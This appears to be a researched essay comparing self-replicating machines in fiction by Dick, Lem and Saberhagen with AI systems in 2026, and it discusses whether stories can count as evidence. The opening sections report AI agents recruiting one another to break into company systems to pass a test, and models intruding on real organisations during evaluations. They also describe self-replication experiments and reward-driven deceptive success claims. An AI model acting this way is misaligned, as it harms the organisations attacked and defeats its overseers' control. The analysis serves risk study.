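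METR's main findings include no case of an agent copying itself. OpenAI started the agents, and the group grew because OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July and they joined in. METR looked at 533 agents that were using the message board during the attack, and more than 90 per cent quickly took part. The group became less active when many agents, including all the main organisers that METR identified, stopped running at about the same time on 12 July. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face cut off the rest by the following day, although OpenAI has said that its agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that.

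A group of agents can therefore grow by recruitment, without any of them reproducing, as long as people keep supplying recruits. The group can also pass on what it has learned. About ten hours after the message board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived. The founder gave it a file of research, and the newcomer took a similar name and became an important organiser, sending roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. When the founder's run ended, the newcomer could continue its project, even though it was not the founder's offspring.

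Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Others recruited agents that had little time left and pressed them to take the same risks. Lem's flies are just as expendable, but they don't choose to sacrifice themselves. OpenAI's agents divided up the work, argued over it and sometimes obstructed one another, as people do in a large organisation.

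Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. After a fourth case came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Breaking into systems is only one part of what a replicator would have to do.

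### Replication in companies' safety frameworks

International statements on AI safety often count self-replication among the few lines that AI must not cross, but the companies that build the most capable models give it less weight in their own rules. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that trigger into a checkpoint, which called for more testing and faster preparation but didn't automatically add protections. According to Live in the Future, version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped it entirely. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists autonomous replication as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it.

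Live in the Future contrasts this with Palisade's result, which came three months after Anthropic's change, and writes that Anthropic's own model could replicate four times out of five. In those cases the model installed Qwen, and Anthropic's own weights never left the company's control. The criticism still has some force, because a company can hardly prepare for an ability it no longer treats as a reason to act.

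The companies' position is defensible if replication is mostly a by-product of other abilities. A model that can break into well-defended computers, earn money and manage servers for weeks is dangerous whether or not it copies itself, and it may cross a threshold for hacking ability first. But the smaller Qwen model spread across Palisade's machines despite being far less capable than the best models available. A model published by someone else could therefore become a replicator while the leading companies were watching only for the most advanced abilities.

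### Condition by condition

The three stories give their machines different advantages, and AI systems have some of them only in part:

| Condition | Dick's autofacs | Lem's flies | Saberhagen's berserkers | AI systems at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The seeds build small replicas | No, and they evolve as a result | Yes, including the purpose | Yes, for anyone who has the weights |
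| Supply | Mine their own ore until it runs out | Sunlight and the planet's own materials | Automated bases | People own and supply every computer, though agents can rent or steal time on them |
| Repair | Repair teams and spare parts | The swarm replaces lost flies | Automated bases | Can restart or fix software, but not replace a broken chip |
| Human helpers | None needed | None needed | Useful but not essential | People launch the agents, publish the weights and run the power stations |
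| Shutdown | Nobody knows how to cancel the order | There is no order to cancel | The makers are dead | The owner can turn off any machine, but many copies may have many owners |
| Variation | No sign of it | Yes, with natural selection | Not by natural selection | The weights stay the same, but agents can change their notes and switch to another model |
| Purpose | To keep supplying people | None | To destroy all life | Comes from training and instructions, and no model is known to have set out to replicate unprompted |

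Variation in AI systems differs from the kind considered in the earlier debate about copying errors. A designer can make errors in the weights as rare as he likes, but much of an agent's behaviour depends on the text it is working from. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter article, describes another Anthropic experiment, in which successive copies of Qwen3.5-9B tried to set up software on unfamiliar hardware. Each received notes on what the previous copy had tried and where it had failed. Lem's flies can improve only through the death of the less successful ones, whereas an agent can write down what it has learned and pass it on. A checksum on the weights would not detect changes passed on this way. The notes can also contain mistakes, which a later copy may take for facts.

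People add more variation by publishing better models every few months. A replicator that can install somebody else's weights, as Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did, can replace its own model with a newer one without having to evolve. The selection among AI systems that Hendrycks fears would then act on whole replicators that people had partly designed.

It is harder to say whether an AI system would have any reason to replicate. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing score, and they decided to attack a company after reasoning about what stood in their way. Nobody had given them that goal. Robert Wiblin, who presents the *80,000 Hours* podcast, gives a similar explanation for why a model might try to get extra computing power for unauthorised use. He says developers reward models for solving problems aggressively or, more exactly, for convincing people that they have solved them. A model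 trained this way might copy itself because more copies would help with its task. It would presumably have no reason to replicate after the task ended, which makes it a less persistent enemy than a berserker. A person could also tell an agent to survive and multiply, as Palisade's researchers did, so the motive need not arise by accident in training.

The largest difference from Dick's and Lem's machines is that these systems reason. An agent that reads and plans might be suspicious of O'Neill's heap of tungsten or Rohan's walk through the canyon, and it might look for a substitute if a supply ran short. But reasoning also makes these systems open to argument, which Dick's representative was not. Some of AISI's models stopped when a step looked wrong, which is some protection, but the Hugging Face agents recognised that their actions were out of bounds and carried on.

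AI systems also run on hardware that people own and must keep supplied. An autofac can dig, smelt and build, and the flies in The Invincible need only light, but no AI system can make a chip or keep a power station going. If the people who do that work stopped, every copy would stop running, many within hours. No system that Palisade, Anthropic or AISI has tested could keep going without people, as the machines in the stories do or could. For now, the worst a population of copies could do by itself is use people's resources while still depending on them, as a parasite does. That would change if companies handed the mines, factories and power stations over to machines, which is part of the slower danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

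Every copy runs on hardware that someone owns and can turn off. A company that runs all its agents on its own computers can turn them all off. But household devices in a hundred countries belong to millions of different people, and nobody can turn them all off, just as nobody could turn off all the computers that the Conficker worm infected.

A replicator in 2026 can therefore be either capable or hard to find, but not both. Large models need expensive servers that draw a lot of electricity, and the servers' owners check the bills. Small models could stay on a television box unnoticed for years, but they are too slow and unreliable there to do much, including copy themselves. If Anthropic is right about how quickly small models are improving, they may soon be able to do the copying, but a $55 box would still give them little computing power.

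## What a story can and cannot show about a real danger

Comparing AI systems with autofacs, flies and berserkers is useful only if people can learn something about real machines from invented ones. Dick, Lem and Saberhagen had no self-copying factories or swarms to observe, so they were free to decide what their machines would do.

### Why a plot is not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case against arguing from stories in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people began by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He argues that people treat the films as history, though he grants that they don't take them for prophecies. They reason as if the war with the machines had happened on another planet like Earth, and ask whether it will happen here too. This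 makes one invented outcome feel more likely than all the outcomes that nobody has filmed.

A storyteller has to choose one outcome, even where a forecaster would divide her belief among many. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. A whole novel written that way would be unreadable, so a writer who has no idea how a machine would behave must describe its behaviour as though he knew. His readers can't tell his considered guesses from details he needed for the plot.

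Adding details to a story makes it more vivid but less probable. If a plot depends on ten independent details and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A short label such as "the berserker scenario" makes the ten details feel like a single assumption.

Yudkowsky worries even more that a story gives people the possibility they start from. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Something as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might begin at odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. It would take 98 bits of evidence to bring that to 1 to 4, and only ten more to reach 256 to 1. Most of the evidence is needed just to make a possibility worth considering, and people who take one from a film consider it without that evidence. Asking whether Dick, Lem or Saberhagen was right about machines carries the same risk, since the truth may be something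 none of them imagined.

Storytellers also choose endings that will interest an audience. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. Such an ending may be more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Lem told the novelist Raymond Federman, in *An Interview with Stanislaw Lem* (1983), that he always gives humanity another chance because a dying patient doesn't interest a doctor. The survival of O'Neill's settlement and the escape of the Invincible therefore don't show how likely those outcomes would really be.

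### Stories as thought experiments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about AI risk, replied to Yudkowsky in 2010 with *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*. He accepts that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight, by which he mainly means a hypothesis that someone had never considered and ought to take seriously. People, unlike a perfect reasoner, haven't already thought of every hypothesis, so a story can improve their thinking without telling them any facts.

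One reader objected that in a sane world people would get their hypotheses from serious analysis, because asking what could happen is more productive than asking what would make an entertaining story. That is a reasonable ideal, but Alfred Marshall's serious analysis of evolving machines stayed unpublished until 1994, thirty years after *The Invincible* came out.

The philosophers De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) make a stronger claim for fiction in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*. They argue that it draws on the same mental abilities as a philosopher's thought experiment. In both, a person changes something about the world and works out what would follow. They think fiction often does this better, because its details put an abstract principle into a setting where people have to live with it. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley can be diverted so that it kills one person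 instead of five, and most people readily agree to divert it. In an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, the leaders of a fleet face a similar choice. They destroy a ship that may have 1,345 passengers aboard, because they suspect that the enemy is tracking the fleet through it. This saves nearly 48,000 people, and a viewer understands why some of the leaders still feel guilty.

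"Autofac" benefits from its details in the same way. Stated in one sentence, the network's shutdown rule would seem sensible to many people. The story makes the rule's flaw much easier to see by showing three men spend an afternoon trying to send back a delivery of milk.

These details can mislead readers, as De Smedt and De Cruz acknowledge. They describe a 2003 experiment by Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues in which people read stories containing information the researchers had made up, and later said they had known it before reading. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* presses the objection further, arguing that fiction can be expected to bias people more than a bare thought experiment does, because novelists add the kind of distorting detail that a good experimenter removes. The tooth marks in the Condor's soap, for example, have no bearing on whether natural selection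 favours simple machines, but they make the flies more frightening.

Lem told Federman that his fiction attempted "mental experiments" and "situational models". He later told the critic Istvan Csicsery-Ronay (1986), in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, that he wanted to model the major problems ahead of humanity. He didn't claim that such models prove anything. Scientists test their models against reality, he said, or the space shuttle could not fly, but a literary model needs no such test, and literature can't support science.

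Stanisław Lem said that he wrote by trial and error, and that when he began *Solaris* he didn't know the planet would have its strange ocean. He didn't design his books as experiments, so a reader who wants a thought experiment from *The Invincible* will have to construct part of it. *Learning from Fiction* argues that, in general, a story supplies only the material, and people learn from it by making their own judgements about what would happen.

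In *Papers on learning from fiction*, the philosopher Greg Currie rejects the comparison with models. He argues that fictions and models each belong to a larger pattern of activity with its own institutions, so calling a novel a model doesn't explain how it could produce knowledge. Readers of *The Invincible* can't rerun the history of Regis III with a weaker cloud. Forgan, by contrast, published the equations for his study of predatory space probes and ran them with many different values, and other researchers then criticised his assumptions.

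A reader can still do something similar on a small scale, by removing an assumption and asking whether the author's conclusion still follows.

### What the three writers stipulated

Each writer states one large assumption openly and relies on another that is easier to miss:

| | What the author states | What the author takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "Autofac" | A war destroyed the knowledge of how to change the network's orders | The factories can make every part they need |
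| *The Invincible* | The machines evolved for millions of years with nobody to interfere | They could copy themselves with changes that their offspring inherited |
| The Berserker stories | The Builders failed to protect themselves from their own weapons | The machines keep the same purpose through thousands of years of copying |

In "Autofac", the war prevents anyone from cancelling the order, but Dick could have used a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose ten governments share the network and all must approve a shutdown. If each is 90 per cent likely to agree and they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Real governments would bargain, which might raise or lower that chance. Even without a war, then, an order can stay in force when most people want to cancel it.

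Dick's conclusion is much less likely to hold without his other assumption, that the autofacs can make all their own parts. The engineers who studied lunar factories expected to import ball bearings and microelectronics. If the autofacs had needed such imports, the network would have run down as those parts wore out, because the war had left nobody to make them. The survivors would still have faced shortages, but they wouldn't have had to fight the factories.

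Lem's millions of years matter less than they seem to, because the time evolution takes depends on how often the machines copy themselves. By the earlier calculation, a variant that leaves 1 per cent more copies can outnumber 100 million rivals in about 1,850 generations. If turning a robot into a fly took a thousand such changes, one after another, it would take nearly two million generations. That is almost two million years if the machines copy themselves once a year, but only about five thousand if they copy themselves daily. These figures leave out the wait for each useful change to appear, which could be much longer.

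The story depends more on the absence of interference. Anyone who had visited Regis III early on would have found a limited number of large robots, which are far easier to destroy than the later clouds of flies. The remaining claim is that selection could produce such machines where nobody is watching. The novel gives no reason to think this would also happen in front of people who wanted to stop it. And if the first automata had copied their plans exactly, the flies would never have evolved, however long the machines were left alone.

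The Builders' mistake matters least. If their exemption had worked, they would have survived, but the Red Race would still be dead and the berserkers would still be hunting everyone else. The main difference is that the Builders could have called the machines off, or an enemy could have forced them to. The berserkers would then be a weapon under their owners' control, but still a danger to the people they were aimed at.

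Saberhagen's stories do need the berserkers' purpose to stay the same. In the earlier example, each berserker builds one more every century and people destroy 40 per cent of the total, so the fleet grows by a fifth. Suppose that one berserker in a thousand is built with a fault that makes it avoid fights, and that its copies inherit the fault. If people never find these machines, their number doubles every century, and they outnumber the fighters after about 1,400 years. The berserkers have been at war for far longer than that, so unless they copy their purpose almost perfectly or destroy the machines that avoid fights, natural selection should by now have made those machines the majority.

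### Did the writers see it coming?

Some admirers credit the stories with predicting real technologies. Hayles lists satellites, the atomic bomb and the internet among the technologies that science fiction writers foresaw, and says that Lem predicted artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike behaviour in programs and machines. Christopher Langton named that field in 1986, more than twenty years after *The Invincible* was published.

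Hayles adds that speculation about self-reproducing systems goes back to the 1940s. Research had also begun before Lem's novel, though few people had heard of the subject. In 1953 the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli used von Neumann's computer at Princeton to run patterns of numbers that copied themselves and mutated. Lem's more original idea was that selection might favor a swarm of simple machines over a clever one. The simulated flocks and shoals that Hayles cites support his idea of how a swarm could work, but they don't show that it would outcompete the clever machine.

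The flies in *The Invincible* matter because they are not intelligent, but a blog post, *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, lists the novel's "intelligent machine swarms" among Lem's successes. The post makes the novel look more prophetic by describing it in terms of what people now expect from AI.

Dick's autofacs resemble automated warehouses, where robots fetch the goods and software reorders the stock, in the service that customers receive. He imagined deliveries without human workers and a complaint form with no box for what the men want to say, a problem familiar to people who have struggled with automated complaints systems. But automation was already a topical subject in 1955, and Kurt Vonnegut had published *Player Piano*, a novel about a society run by automatic factories, three years earlier. The similarity in service also has little to do with whether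 machines could take over. A warehouse doesn't mine ore or build more warehouses, and its owner can close it.

Claims of foresight also leave out the stories whose predictions did not come true. Freitas and Merkle cite about twenty works of fiction on self-copying robots and related machines, published between the 1920s and the 2000s. They include *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), a lesser-known novel by Dick about a computer that can expand and rebuild itself. Suppose a hundred writers each have a 5 per cent chance of describing something that later comes true. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, and on average five will. Readers remember those five and credit them with foresight. Showing that a writer had real foresight would require counting the failed predictions too.

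Lem liked that idea. He suggested to Csicsery-Ronay that somebody should list Lem's published ideas and compare them with what scientists and engineers had done, and said that Gerhard Vowe had tried this for computer science. Lem thought he had been quite far off on details but had judged the broad movements of civilisation rather well, though such a loose test is hard to fail. He was harder on professional futurologists, complaining that those at places like the RAND Corporation had written hundreds of scenarios without foreseeing the rise of militant Islam.

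### Who used the stories, and who didn't need them

Freitas and Merkle mention "Autofac" in a footnote to their account of Moore's artificial plants, where they discuss who first described replicating machines. They suggest that a modern reader might see the factory's seeds as self-replicating nanorobots, but this reads a later idea back into the story. Moore based his proposal on von Neumann's machine and took nothing from Dick's plot. Fiction writers did take ideas from engineering. Poul Anderson's story "Epilogue" (1962) has factory barges that copy themselves using minerals from seawater, and Freitas and Merkle think he got them from Moore.

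Lem probably didn't get his machines from Dick. In an interview on Culture.pl, the science fiction writer Marek Oramus says that Lem knew no Western science fiction until the mid-1960s and wrote *Summa Technologiae* with almost no Western material. Oramus may exaggerate, since Lem had read Norbert Wiener on cybernetics years before. Lem could read Russian, so he might have come across Dneprov's crabs, which appeared four years before *The Invincible* began as a serial.

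Lem did reinvent ideas that already existed. While finishing his novel *Peace on Earth*, he thought of computer programs that behave like viruses, an idea he found almost too far-fetched to use. He then read in *Newsweek* and *Scientific American* about Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a computer's memory. Roboticists have also found the novel useful, and Robohub's *Peace on Earth (1987)* (2022) recommends it to readers who want to broaden their ideas about robots and swarms.

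Saberhagen's influence is the easiest to trace, because Brin named the berserkers as his model for deadly probes and other writers named a hypothesis after them. Saberhagen gave astronomers a memorable example and a convenient name, but the reasoning doesn't depend on his stories. Once astronomers had accepted that one species could fill the galaxy with self-copying probes, they only had to ask what would happen if that species were hostile.

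Writers on AI risk have borrowed from Lem as well. Yudkowsky's *On Fleshling Safety* (2025) is a dialogue between two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, named after Trurl and Klapaucius, the robot inventors in Lem's *The Cyberiad*. At least one reader accused Yudkowsky of generalising from fictional evidence, because he had invented the events that prove one of the speakers wrong. METR's account of rogue replication relies instead on estimates of what criminals earn and how well AI agents could hide their computers, and anyone who doubts its conclusion can check those estimates.
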